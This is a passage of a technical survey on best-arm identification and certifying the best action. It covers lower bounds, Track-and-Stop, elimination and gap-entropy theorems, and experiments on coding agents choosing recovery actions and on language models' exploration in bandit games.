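If the two repairs are exactly tied, the proof implies that each anytime-valid rule in the table stops with probability at most δ, or at most 2δ if the rule allows δ for an error in each direction. So at δ = 0.05, an agent that stops only to announce a winner will keep comparing the repairs forever in at least nine runs out of ten. δ-correctness allows this because it does not require the agent to stop unless there is a single best action.

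If the agent declares a tolerance ε in advance, it can stop as soon as its interval for the difference shows that the leader is at most ε worse than the other repair. The interval keeps narrowing whatever the results are, so the agent must eventually stop. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, an agent using a mixture boundary tuned for this rule stops after at most about 1,850 executions of each repair, even if the two are exactly tied.

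## Several actions: what each rival adds and how samples are divided

Suppose the coding agent reconsiders clearing the cache, which succeeds 30% of the time, and adds a fourth repair, restarting the machine, which succeeds 20% of the time. Pinning, at 60%, now has three rivals, with margins of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. To certify pinning, the agent has to rule out all three, so each rival adds to the number of executions needed. The agent also has to decide how to divide its executions among the repairs, which made little difference when there were only two.

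### A minimum for every rival

The change-of-measure argument of the previous section gives each rival its own minimum. Compare the real problem with one in which reverting succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time and the other repairs stay as they are. Only executions of reverting help to tell these two problems apart, so all the required evidence has to come from them. For Gaussian results with variance σ², a rival with margin $\Delta_i$ therefore needs

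$$\mathbb{E}[N_i]\ \ge\ \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta_i^2}\,\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta)$$

executions. With σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, this is about 133 for reverting, 15 for clearing the cache and 8 for restarting. Adding up the rivals gives a total of at least 2σ²·H·kl(δ, 1−δ), where H is the hardness, the sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$.

This is the classical bound of order H·ln(1/δ). Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved a version of it for success-or-failure results in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. In their version, if the agent accepts any action within ε of the best, a rival closer than ε counts as if its margin were ε. Rivals that succeed less than about 59% as often as the best action are left out of the sum. The theorem also requires δ to be below about 0.00004, so it doesn't cover δ = 0.05, although the change-of-measure version does.

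For the four repairs,

$$H=\frac{1}{0.1^2}+\frac{1}{0.3^2}+\frac{1}{0.4^2}\approx 100+11.1+6.3=117.4,$$

and reverting, the nearest rival, supplies 85% of the total. Now suppose the agent adds 100 more repairs, each with a margin of 0.3. Each adds only 11.1, but together they add 1,111. H rises to about 1,228, and reverting's share falls to 8%. No single one of the new repairs is a serious candidate, yet as a group they now determine the cost. An agent that asks a model for a long list of candidates should expect this, since the agent has to execute even a poor candidate several times before it can rule it out.

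The bound assumes that the agent knows nothing about the success rates. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also studied an agent that knows the list of rates but not which action has which rate. To find an action within ε of the best among n, this agent needs on the order of (n + ln(1/δ))/ε² executions on average, while an agent without the list can need n·ln(1/δ)/ε². The list lets the agent make the extra executions needed for a low error level roughly once, rather than once for every rival.

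The number of samples a rival adds also depends on how noisy its results are. *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification* (Lu, Tao and Zhang, 2021) replaces $1/\Delta_i^2$ with $\sigma_i^2/\Delta_i^2+1/\Delta_i$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of action i's results. In one of the paper's examples, n actions have success probabilities evenly spaced from 1 − 1/n down to 0. H then grows like n², while the paper's bound grows like n·ln n, because the closest rivals almost always succeed and so their results vary little.

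### The exact limit as a game

The sum over rivals is too low because it looks at one alternative problem at a time and leaves out the executions of pinning. Garivier and Kaufmann combine all the alternatives in a single bound. Let $w_a$ be the proportion of executions that go to action a. Then every δ-correct procedure satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\ \ge\ T^*(\mu)\,\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta),\qquad \frac{1}{T^*(\mu)}=\sup_{w}\ \inf_{\lambda\in\mathrm{Alt}(\mu)}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\lambda_a),$$

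where τ is the total number of executions, μ lists the true values, and Alt(μ) is the set of problems in which a different action is best.

The formula describes a game in which the agent chooses how to divide its executions among the actions. An opponent who knows the division then chooses the alternative problem that is hardest to tell apart from the real one. The sum is the average evidence per execution against that alternative, and 1/T* is the highest average the agent can guarantee.

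For any division, the opponent's best move is simple. It picks one rival, moves the values of pinning and that rival to their weighted average, and leaves everything else alone. In the Gaussian case, the evidence per execution against this alternative is

$$\frac{w_1w_a}{w_1+w_a}\cdot\frac{\Delta_a^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $w_1$ is pinning's proportion and $w_a$ the rival's. At the best division this quantity is the same for every rival. Otherwise the agent could take executions away from a rival that is easy to rule out and use them on one that is harder.

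The table gives the best divisions for the build case, using the Gaussian approximation with σ = 1/2.

| Repair | Margin | Share with four repairs | Share after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | – | 47.9% | 13.7% |
| Reverting | 0.1 | 47.8% | 11.6% |
| Clearing the cache | 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Restarting | 0.4 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| The 100 added repairs together | 0.3 | – | 73.5% |

At δ = 0.05 the bound is about 554 executions with four repairs, only 24 more than for pinning and reverting alone. If the agent divided its executions equally among the four, the corresponding figure would be 1,060. Adding the 100 repairs increases H tenfold but increases the exact bound less than fourfold, to about 2,110. One reason is that each execution of pinning counts toward the comparison with every rival. In the Gaussian case, the best division gives pinning a share whose square is the sum of the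 squared shares of all its rivals. Pinning therefore gets about 19 times as many executions as any one of the added repairs.

H is still a fair guide to T*. Garivier and Kaufmann show that in the Gaussian case T* lies between $2\sigma^2(H+1/\Delta_{\min}^2)$ and twice that, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest margin. For success-or-failure results, the best division can give the runner-up more executions than the best action. With success rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, for example, the runner-up gets 42% of the executions and the best action gets 39%.

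### Track-and-Stop

The best division of samples depends on the true success rates, which the agent doesn't know. Garivier and Kaufmann's *Track-and-Stop* procedure estimates this division and samples according to the latest estimate. The agent repeats four steps after every execution.

It first updates its estimate of each repair's success rate. Suppose that, after 400 executions, pinning has succeeded in 109 of 182 attempts, reverting in 91 of 182, clearing the cache in 5 of 18 and restarting in 4 of 18.

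It then computes the best division of samples as if these estimates were the true rates. This means solving one equation in one unknown, and the computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. Here the target is about 190 executions each for pinning and reverting.

Next the agent picks the repair furthest below its target, in this case pinning or reverting. But if any repair has had fewer than √t − K/2 executions, where t is the number of executions so far and K is the number of actions, the agent runs the least-tried repair instead. After 400 executions with four repairs, this minimum is 18. Without it, a few early failures could make a good repair look so poor that the agent never tried it again or corrected its estimate.

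Finally it tests whether to stop, using the likelihood-ratio statistic of the previous section, extended to unequal numbers of executions. The statistic compares the current leader with each rival separately. In this example it is about 1.8 against reverting, 3.5 against clearing the cache and 4.8 against restarting. The agent stops when the smallest of these exceeds a threshold. For success-or-failure results, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that the threshold

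$$\beta(t,\delta)=\ln\frac{2t(K-1)}{\delta}$$

keeps the error probability below δ, whatever rule chooses the actions. Here the threshold is 10.8, so the agent continues. The smallest statistic equals t times the opponent's best result in the game, with estimated rates and actual proportions in place of the true rates and best proportions. The same calculation therefore tells the agent what to execute and when to stop.

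Once the rates and proportions settle, the smallest statistic grows by about 1/T* per execution. With four repairs and δ = 0.05, it reaches the threshold after about 2,650 executions, nearly five times the lower bound.

### Successive elimination

*Successive elimination* is older and simpler. In the version that Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems*, analyze, the agent executes every surviving action once per round. It then drops any action whose observed success rate is too far below the leader's, and it stops when one action is left. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of executions is at most of order

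$$\sum_{i}\frac{\ln\big(K/(\delta\Delta_i)\big)}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Suppose the agent uses the simple intervals of the previous section, with the error level divided among four repairs instead of two. It typically drops restarting after about 196 rounds, clearing the cache after 377 and reverting after 4,370, for a total of about 9,300 executions. Keeping all four repairs until the end would take about 17,500. Elimination needs more executions than Track-and-Stop mostly because these intervals are loose. If the agent instead drops repairs using Garivier and Kaufmann's likelihood-ratio test, elimination needs about 2,730 executions, 3% more than Track-and-Stop.

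The comparison changes when there are many rivals. The figures below show roughly when the expected evidence reaches each procedure's threshold at δ = 0.05.

| Procedure | Four repairs | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lower bound | 554 | 2,110 |
| Track-and-Stop | 2,650 | 14,200 |
| Elimination by likelihood ratio | 2,730 | 24,300 |
| Elimination by separate intervals | 9,300 | 56,600 |

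With 104 repairs, elimination by likelihood ratio needs about 70% more executions than Track-and-Stop. Under elimination, the agent executes each surviving added repair as often as pinning, so both estimates in a comparison are equally uncertain. Track-and-Stop executes pinning far more often than each rival, so pinning's estimate is precise and most of the noise comes from the rival's. When there are many equal rivals, this nearly halves the executions each one needs.

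Garivier and Kaufmann compared the two approaches in simulations at δ = 0.1, averaging over 3,000 runs. With success rates of 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40, Track-and-Stop needed 4,052 executions, elimination by likelihood ratio 4,516, and an elimination rule with separate intervals 9,590. With rates of 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, the averages were 1,406, 3,078 and 3,334, in the same order. Garivier and Kaufmann attribute Track-and-Stop's large advantage in the second problem to elimination having to execute its last two survivors equally often. This can be only part of the reason, because by their own formula the equal division should require only about 15% more executions there.

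Elimination is also easier to run in batches, since the agent knows all of a round's executions before the round starts. For a few repairs that each take 20 minutes to test, batching could easily matter more than a 3% saving.

### Why a guarantee for tiny δ can mislead

Garivier and Kaufmann prove that Track-and-Stop is asymptotically optimal. As δ tends to zero, its expected number of executions divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T*, and no procedure can achieve a lower limit. But with four repairs and δ = 0.05, it needs nearly five times as many executions as the lower bound.

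The stopping threshold accounts for this difference. After 2,650 executions the threshold is about 12.7, and ln(1/δ) contributes only 3.0 of it. The rest corrects for repeated checking and the number of rivals. As δ shrinks, ln(1/δ) grows and the rest hardly changes. At δ = 10⁻²⁰, Track-and-Stop needs about 12,000 executions and the bound is about 9,600, so the excess falls to 24%, but few agents need an error level that low. In simulations, Garivier and Kaufmann found even the smaller threshold ln((ln t + 1)/δ) more cautious than necessary, though their proofs don't cover it. With that threshold, the agent would stop after about 1,060 executions instead of 2,650.

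A better threshold would not remove the whole difference, because the agent also has to learn how to divide its executions among the actions. With 104 repairs, the exact bound corresponds to about 290 executions of pinning and 15 of each of the 101 repairs with a margin of 0.3, which succeed 30% of the time. After 15 executions each, one or two of these 101 repairs will typically have succeeded at least nine times, at least matching pinning's true rate of 60%. The agent can't yet know that they were lucky, so it has to execute them more often than the best division allows. These extra executions can be a large part of the total at δ = 0.05, but they become negligible when δ is tiny because the agent then executes every action so many times.

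Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017), in *The Simulator*, prove that such a difference is sometimes unavoidable. They ask how hard it is to tell a good division of samples from a bad one with the data so far, rather than how much information a fixed division could collect. In a problem where the values obey known constraints, they find a substantial gap between the sample complexity at moderate confidence and the sample complexity in the limit of small δ.

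### Gap entropy

Researchers spent about two decades working out how many extra samples an agent needs when it doesn't know the margins. Even-Dar and colleagues' bound multiplies each rival's $1/\Delta_i^2$ by a logarithm that includes both the number of actions and the margin. Two later algorithms, Exponential-Gap Elimination and lil' UCB, removed the number of actions from this factor and reduced its dependence on the margin to an iterated logarithm, ln ln(1/Δᵢ), for each rival. Farrell's theorem (see the previous section) makes this term unavoidable for two actions, but it was unclear whether the term is also unavoidable for each additional rival.

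In 2016 Chen and Li conjectured that it does not. They proposed that the extra cost depends on how the hardness is spread across margins of different sizes. Their measure, the *gap entropy*, takes three steps to compute:

1. Group the rivals by margin, so that each group covers a factor of two: from 1/2 up to 1, from 1/4 up to 1/2, from 1/8 up to 1/4, and so on.
2. Add up $1/\Delta_i^2$ within each group k, and divide by H to get the group's share, $p_k$.
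3. Compute the entropy of the shares, $\mathrm{Ent}=\sum_k p_k\ln(1/p_k)$.

The entropy is zero if all the margins fall in one group. Its maximum, reached when all groups have equal shares, is the logarithm of the number of groups. For the four repairs, reverting is in one group with 85% of H and the other two rivals are in another with 15%, so the entropy is about 0.42. After the agent adds 100 repairs at margin 0.3, the first group's share falls to 8%, the second's rises to 92%, and the entropy falls to 0.28. H is much larger, but the entropy is lower because more of H now comes from margins of similar size.

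*Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (Yao, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) describes a family of problems in which groups of very different sizes contribute equally. The following example has five groups.

| Margin | Number of rivals | Each rival adds to H | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 1/4 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 1/8 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 256 | 1,024 |
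| 1/32 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Three quarters of the 341 rivals have a margin of 1/2, but together they account for only a fifth of H, the same share as the single rival with a margin of 1/32. The entropy is ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

To see where the entropy comes from, consider an elimination procedure that removes one group at a time, starting with the largest margins. It risks dropping the best action at every stage, so it has to divide its total error allowance δ among the groups. If group k gets $\delta_k$, removing that group costs about $H_k\ln(1/\delta_k)$ executions, where $H_k$ is the group's total. The cheapest division gives each group an allowance in proportion to its share, $\delta_k=\delta p_k$, and the total is then

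$$\sum_k H_k\ln\frac{1}{\delta p_k}=H\left(\ln\frac1\delta+\mathrm{Ent}\right).$$

With five equal groups and δ = 0.05, each group gets an error allowance of 0.01. The logarithm rises from ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so the number of samples needed is about 54% higher than for a single group with the same H.

The entropy can't become very large in practice. Chen and Li note that its maximum grows only as the iterated logarithm of the number of actions. In Yao and colleagues' family of problems, the entropy reaches ln(1/0.05) only when there are 20 groups, which means about 370 billion rivals. For a realistic list of actions, the margins and the choice of stopping rule affect the number of samples needed much more.

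### The proofs of September 2026

The calculation above suggests an answer but doesn't prove it. It doesn't rule out a cleverer procedure that avoids the extra samples that the entropy adds, and it doesn't give an algorithm, because the agent doesn't know the shares in advance. In 2017 Chen, Li and Mingda Qiao came close to settling both points. Their lower bound covered only margins that are powers of two and algorithms that never become slower when a rival is removed, and their algorithm's bound had an extra factor on the two-action term. In September 2026 Yao and colleagues proved both of Chen and Li's conjectures in full, as did Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026) in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*.

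The theorem about the best achievable cost applies to every δ below 0.1. For each problem, it considers all δ-correct algorithms, averages each one's expected number of executions over every possible ordering of the actions, and takes the lowest average. This lowest average is of order

$$H\left(\ln\frac1\delta+\mathrm{Ent}\right).$$

The theorem averages over orderings because an algorithm could start by guessing that the first action on the list is best and look for evidence to confirm it. It would be fast whenever the guess was right, but that speed would not reflect the difficulty of the problem. The theorem still allows an algorithm designed around the margins of one particular problem, provided that it remains δ-correct on all the others.

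To show that no algorithm can avoid the entropy, Aronow and colleagues shuffle the actions and count how often an algorithm executes a randomly chosen rival from each group. A rival with a margin near $2^{-r}$ must be executed on the order of $4^r$ times, so an efficient algorithm's count usually falls in a window around $4^r$. The windows of well-separated groups don't overlap. If all these counts came from the same problem, the probabilities of falling in each window could add up to at most one, which would limit how many groups an algorithm can handle efficiently.

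But the counts for different groups come from different random choices. The proof avoids this problem by changing two values at once. It raises the chosen rival to a tie with the best action and gives the chosen rival's old value to another rival from one fixed group. After the shuffle, the problem is the same whichever group the chosen rival came from. If an algorithm executes a group's rivals at most a·$4^r$ times each on average, that group's window still has a probability of at least $e^{-2a}/4$ in this common problem. Only a limited number of groups can therefore have a small a, and adding up the executions gives a total of at least H·Ent/32. The windows work much like those Agrawal and colleagues used for a single unknown margin, but here they belong to different groups of rivals.

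The other conjecture concerned a single algorithm that knows only the number of actions and δ. Both groups constructed one whose expected number of executions is at most of order

$$H\left(\ln\frac1\delta+\mathrm{Ent}\right)+\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\ln\ln\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}}.$$

The second term is the iterated-logarithm cost for two actions, and the agent pays it only for the nearest rival. (For margins near 1, where the double logarithm is negative or undefined, the theorems use a positive version of it.)

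The shares are unknown, so Aronow and colleagues' algorithm uses the number of surviving actions, which it can observe. When it is testing margins near $2^{-r}$, it multiplies this number by $4^r$ and divides by a budget for the whole stage. The ratio determines how much of the error allowance it uses. If the budget is too small, the algorithm restarts with all the actions and a budget 100 times as large. Once the budget is large enough, the probability of another restart is below 1/200. Each further stage therefore adds at most half as much to the expected number of samples as the one before, and the total stays within a constant factor of the target.

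These theorems show how the number of executions scales, but their constants are far too large for an agent to use in planning how many it needs. Yao and colleagues' lower bound is one fifth of H·(ln(1/δ) + Ent), while the verified upper bound for their single algorithm has a constant of about 12 trillion. For four Gaussian actions with the margins of the build case, the upper bound guarantees only that the algorithm stops within an average of about 7 quadrillion executions. They did not try to reduce the constants, and the true average is certainly much lower, but Track-and-Stop is the better choice for a short list of repairs.

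Yao and colleagues also checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did most of the derivation and the formalization. The Lean proofs cover the definitions, both main theorems with their explicit constants, and the result that the single algorithm stops with probability one. They differ from the printed proofs in places. For example, the verified algorithms are variants that use a predetermined number of executions in each run, which changes only the constants. The check does not cover Aronow and colleagues' separate proof.

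The lower bound assumes independent Gaussian results with variance 1, values between 0 and 1, and a single best action, as does Yao and colleagues' algorithm. Aronow and colleagues' algorithm works for any results whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance 1, including successes and failures. An agent that counts successes can therefore rely on their upper bound, but the matching lower bound isn't proved for its case. Both papers assume a finite list of actions fixed before sampling starts, so they don't cover a model that can keep proposing new ones. They also treat the actions as unrelated, so they don't show how many fewer samples an agent might need if one repair's result also gave information about the others.

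## Experiments on agents: which margins can be certified in practice

Xu and colleagues used repeated trials to compare three recoveries for real agents (retrying, verifying and replacing the agent). They took 12 saved states from RecoveryBench, a benchmark that restarts agents from the middle of failed command-line tasks, and tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol). They ran each recovery eight times for every combination of state and model, which made 864 executions. Only 47 earned any reward, and in 487 the model failed to follow the recovery protocol.

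Another experiment used the same recoveries on planning tasks, where success is more common. In each task, the model starts from a mediocre plan and has to pick the set of items with the highest total benefit, within limits on cost, time and number. It succeeds only if its set is exactly optimal. Two groups of 24 tasks, again with three models and eight executions per recovery, gave 3,456 executions.

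### What a certificate costs

Xu and colleagues' certificate uses a number of executions chosen in advance. After n executions of each of m actions, the agent certifies action a if its observed success rate satisfies

$$\hat\mu_a>\max_{b\neq a}\hat\mu_b+2\rho_n,\qquad \rho_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and otherwise it abstains. This is the interval rule from the first section, since a lead of more than 2ρₙ means that the leader's interval lies wholly above all the others.

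For three actions and δ = 0.05, the required lead is √(9.575/n), which equals the margin Δ when n = 9.575/Δ². With that many executions, a certificate is far from assured, because the observed lead over a rival falls below the true margin about half the time. The analysis guarantees a certificate with probability 95% at four times as many executions.

| Margin | Executions per action until the required lead equals the margin | Executions per action for a guaranteed 95% chance |
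|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 | 240 |
| 0.10 | 960 | 3,830 |
| 0.06 | 2,660 | 10,640 |

Xu and colleagues tested the rule on simulated actions with known success rates, in 360,000 comparisons for each kind of problem and sample size. At a margin of 0.40, the rule certified the winner in 40.5% of comparisons with 64 executions per action, and in 97.9% with 128. At a margin of 0.06, it did so in 136 of the 360,000 comparisons, or 0.04%, even with 512 executions.

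The formula explains these figures. With 64 executions, the required lead is 0.387. When the success rates are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, the winner leads any one rival by that much slightly more than half the time, but it has to lead both, and the chance of that is about 40% by a normal approximation. With 512 executions, the required lead is still 0.137, more than twice the margin of 0.06.

None of the simulated comparisons produced a false certificate, although δ = 0.05 allows one in twenty. The rule is stricter than necessary. If two actions both succeed half the time, the required lead is about 4.4 standard deviations of the difference between their observed rates, and chance produces a lead that large less than once in 50,000 comparisons. When the executions of different actions are independent, the agent can apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between two averages, which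 reduces the numbers in the middle column to about 23, 370 and 1,025. The 370 at a margin of 0.10 is much closer to the theoretical minimum for two actions, about 265 executions of each.

Xu and colleagues' main experiments executed each action eight times. With eight executions, their rule requires a lead of 1.09, but success rates can't differ by more than 1. The rule would therefore have abstained even if one recovery action had succeeded all eight times and the others had always failed. No result can satisfy the rule with fewer than 10 executions per action.

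In a pilot, they ran up to 32 executions per action, using the smaller model Qwen3-8B, 12 other saved states and exact binomial intervals instead of Hoeffding's. They tested only whether verifying was among the best recoveries. One state gave a positive certificate, but none did when they widened the intervals to cover all 12 states and two scoring methods at once.

A larger sample might not have helped much. If any correct answer counts as a success, all 96 executions succeeded in two of the states and all 96 failed in six. The three recoveries therefore had identical records in those eight states, and the margins between them may well be zero or close to it.

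Very different actions can have margins large enough to certify. Xu and colleagues also replayed workflows with injected faults. Replacing the agent completed 89% of the 112 cases, compared with 44% for verifying and 27% for retrying. Certifying the 0.45 margin between replacing and verifying requires about 47 executions per action, though these percentages are averages and the margin in a single case could be quite different. Xu and colleagues put typical differences between recoveries at 5 to 10 percentage points. Certifying a 10-point difference requires roughly 960 executions per action, and a 5-point difference requires roughly 3,800.

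In the planning tasks, one execution by Terra used about 22,500 tokens, most of them cached input. Certifying a margin of 0.10 among three actions takes 2,880 executions, so a single decision would use about 65 million tokens.

### Why agreement is no substitute

A less demanding approach is to run a comparison twice and trust the result if the same action wins both times. Xu and colleagues measured how often two independent blocks of executions give the same set of best actions, including ties, which they call *set agreement*.

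With one execution per recovery, Luna's agreement on the command-line tasks was 85.4%, but the recoveries it selected succeeded in 1.4% of fresh executions. In every matching pair of blocks, all three recoveries had failed both times and so tied for best.

Actions don't have to differ at all to produce high agreement. If three actions each succeed with probability p, two blocks of one execution per action agree with probability

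$$A(p)=\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big)^3+2\big(p(1-p)\big)^3.$$

The first term is the probability that each action gives the same result in both blocks. The second is the probability that all the actions succeed in one block and all fail in the other, which counts as agreement because both blocks are three-way ties. The agreement is 74% at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95.

More executions break ties, so agreement can fall while the selected actions stay just as good. For Terra on the second group of planning tasks, agreement fell from 40.4% with one execution per recovery to 8.3% with four, but the success rate of the selected recoveries stayed at about 76%. On the first group, Terra's agreement with one execution was 31.8%, but ties accounted for 31.0 percentage points of that, and the two blocks had the same single winner less than 1% of the time.

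Even a complete record of which action leads can't distinguish success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 from rates of 0.2 and 0.1, as the first section mentioned. Xu and colleagues' proof starts from the better pair. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two actions' results in one round, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and define

$$Y_1'=1-Y_2,\qquad Y_2'=1-Y_1.$$

Y₁′ and Y₂′ are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, so they behave exactly like the results of two much worse actions. But Y₁′ − Y₂′ = Y₁ − Y₂ in every round, so both pairs of actions have the same running difference in successes and the same leader, or a tie, after every round.

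For both pairs, the first action wins a single round 18% of the time, loses it 8% of the time and ties 74% of the time. No other pair of success rates produces these frequencies. The average success rate of the two actions identifies the real pair, since it is 0.85 for the good pair and 0.15 for the bad one.

A certificate shows that one action beats the alternatives, but not how often that action succeeds. The success counts used to compute the certificate also give an interval of ±ρₙ around the winner's own success rate, without further trials. The agent should check both the certificate and this interval before it acts.

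Repeated agreement on a single winner is some evidence. If two repairs are equally good, six independent blocks will all favor the same one at most 3% of the time, so unanimity over six blocks is a valid test at δ = 0.05, but it wastes data. When pinning succeeds 60% of the time and reverting 50%, six blocks of 50 executions per repair all favor pinning about 30% of the time. An ordinary test at the 5% level on the same 300 executions per repair detects the difference about 70% of the time, because the pooled counts reflect the size of each block's lead.

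Agreement was also a poor guide to choosing a model. On the command-line tasks, picking the model with the highest agreement and then its most successful recovery led to 1.3% success on fresh executions, compared with 6.5% for picking the model and recovery with the highest observed success rate. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 12 states (the 95% interval for the 6.5% is 0 to 17%). But states with more agreement also tended to have less success, for every model and sample size.

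### A task with 50 steps

Suppose an agent needs a certificate at every step of a 50-step task. If each certificate had an error level of 0.05, up to 2.5 of them could be false on average. If the agent instead uses an error level of δ = 0.001 at each step, the probability of any false certificate is at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, even if errors at different steps are related.

The stricter error level accounts for only a small part of the additional executions. In the lower bound for two actions, the factor kl(δ, 1−δ) rises from 2.65 to about 6.9, so each step requires 2.6 times as many executions. The agent also has to repeat the sampling at all 50 steps, because it can't use results from one state to certify an action in the next. At a margin of 0.10, the minimum rises from 530 executions for one decision to about 69,000 for the task.

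With Xu and colleagues' certificate and three actions, an agent needs about 16,300 executions to certify its choice at every step of a 50-step task if every margin is 0.40, 261,000 if every margin is 0.10, and 725,000 if every margin is 0.06. Each execution has to run to the end of the task before it returns a result, which takes 50 steps from the first step and about 25 on average over all starting points. At a margin of 0.10, certifying the whole task would therefore take about 6.7 million steps.

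Large margins can't occur at every step unless the agent already chooses well. Suppose the agent replaces its usual choice with the best action at step one, then at step two as well, and so on. Each switch raises its probability of success by the difference between the best action's value and the average value of what it would have chosen. These gains add up to at most 1. Where the margin is 0.40 and the agent would choose a worse action at least half the time, the gain is at least 0.20, so a task can contain at most five such steps on average.

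An agent could therefore reserve certification for a few decisions. If it certifies five steps at δ = 0.01 each, with three actions per step and margins of 0.40, it needs 80 executions per action at each step, or 1,200 in total. It can choose these steps as it goes along, as long as it commits to certifying a step before seeing any of that step's results. At the other steps, it has to act without a certificate or defer.

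### States that cannot be restored

All these numbers assume the agent can restore the state. After an irreversible step such as sending an email, it has only one result, for the action it took.

Even one execution of each action would be too few. If both actions succeed half the time, one will succeed and the other fail in half of all cases, far more often than δ = 0.05 allows. To compare two actions, the agent needs to execute each at least three times. With three executions each, it can certify a winner only if one action succeeds every time and the other fails every time. When the actions are equally good, this happens at most about 3% of the time.

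Alternatively, the agent can test the actions in a simulated copy of the state. It can then sample freely, but it certifies the margin in the copy, which may differ from the margin in the real state.

Another approach is to compare the actions once, over many similar states, and always use the one that does best on average. Xu and colleagues chose verifying this way, using 36 calls on six development tasks. On the first group of planning tasks, Terra succeeded 77.1% of the time by always verifying, with one call per decision. When it tried every recovery four times in each new state and used the apparent winner, it needed 13 calls per decision and succeeded 71.0% of the time. The difference could be chance, but the 95% interval rules out a benefit of more than about 3.5 percentage points from the 12 extra calls.

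The action that is best on average may still be wrong in a particular state. Xu and colleagues took an archive of 48 cases with different faults and shuffled each recovery's results among the cases. This changed the conclusion in four to six of them. Each recovery was executed only twice per case, so some of the changes are probably noise.

### Executions that are not independent

The certificate also requires repeated executions of the same action to be independent, which they may not be if the agent reuses random seeds or always takes the model's most likely output. (The results of different actions in the same round may depend on each other.)

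Suppose executions come in groups of g, and any two results in a group have correlation r. The variance of the average is 1 + (g − 1)r times what it would be with independent results. For groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 960 executions carry about as much information as 340 independent ones. An agent that ignores this will use intervals that are too narrow, and its error rate may exceed the level it set.

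For the planning tasks, Xu and colleagues started every call in a fresh context, and for the second group they also shuffled the order of the calls. They caution that these steps don't establish that the provider's samples are independent.

### Do models gather enough evidence unaided?

In the experiments above, the researchers fixed the number of executions. A deployed agent often has to decide what to try next and when it has seen enough. Bandit games test how well a language model makes these decisions, although the model's aim is usually to earn rewards, not to certify a winner.

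Early results depended heavily on the prompt. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva et al., 2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which language models could explore only with suitable prompts and summaries of past results. The paper's own tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models. Telling a model to find out which arm had the highest success probability worked better than telling it to pull that arm. With two arms, GPT-4 was competitive with classical algorithms at margins of 0.4 and above but struggled at 0.2, where a certificate requires at least four times as many trials as at 0.4.

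Newer models have shown a more specific problem, committing to one option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each choice, the prompt showed how often the model had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right, and it included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. In many runs they chose one peer almost every time, often the worse one. UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimates of less-tried options, mostly favored the better peer while still trying the other.

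Some wrong choices are unavoidable at this margin. Fifty rounds are less than a tenth of the minimum for a certificate, and a player who split them evenly would see the worse peer ahead about 20% of the time. The models also stopped testing the other peer early, which is stronger evidence of a problem than the wrong choices. When Choi and colleagues varied one peer's success rate from 10% to 90%, the models' choices stayed polarized, even when both peers were equally good. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but still often settled on one peer.

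Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found similar behavior in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Each model chose between two planets that might hold gold, in 200 runs of 100 trials per condition. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time and the sampling setting was the least random, the models chose the same planet in at least 80% of trials in 90% to 97% of runs. After a trial without gold, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

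When the planets paid off 75% and 25% of the time, the models chose the better one in 95% to 98% of trials under the same setting. This earns high rewards but leaves only two to five of the 100 trials for the other planet. A planet that pays off half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, so two failures are weak evidence of its true rate. Certifying the better planet at this margin with δ = 0.05 takes a minimum of about 20 trials in total, so the models could easily have collected enough evidence in 100.

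The high scores may also overstate the models' ability, because the models nearly always chose planet X first, and X was the better planet whenever the two differed. Wang and colleagues also restricted each answer to a single token, which left no room for reasoning. Allowing more random outputs was not a reliable remedy, since Gemini-2.5 chose the better planet only 65% of the time at the most random setting.

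In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b typically settled on its next move in a grid world about halfway through its reasoning, so a model that reasons for longer isn't necessarily still considering alternatives. The newest model in the bandit experiments described here is GPT-5, which is older than the GPT-5.6 models that Xu and colleagues used, so current models may do better.

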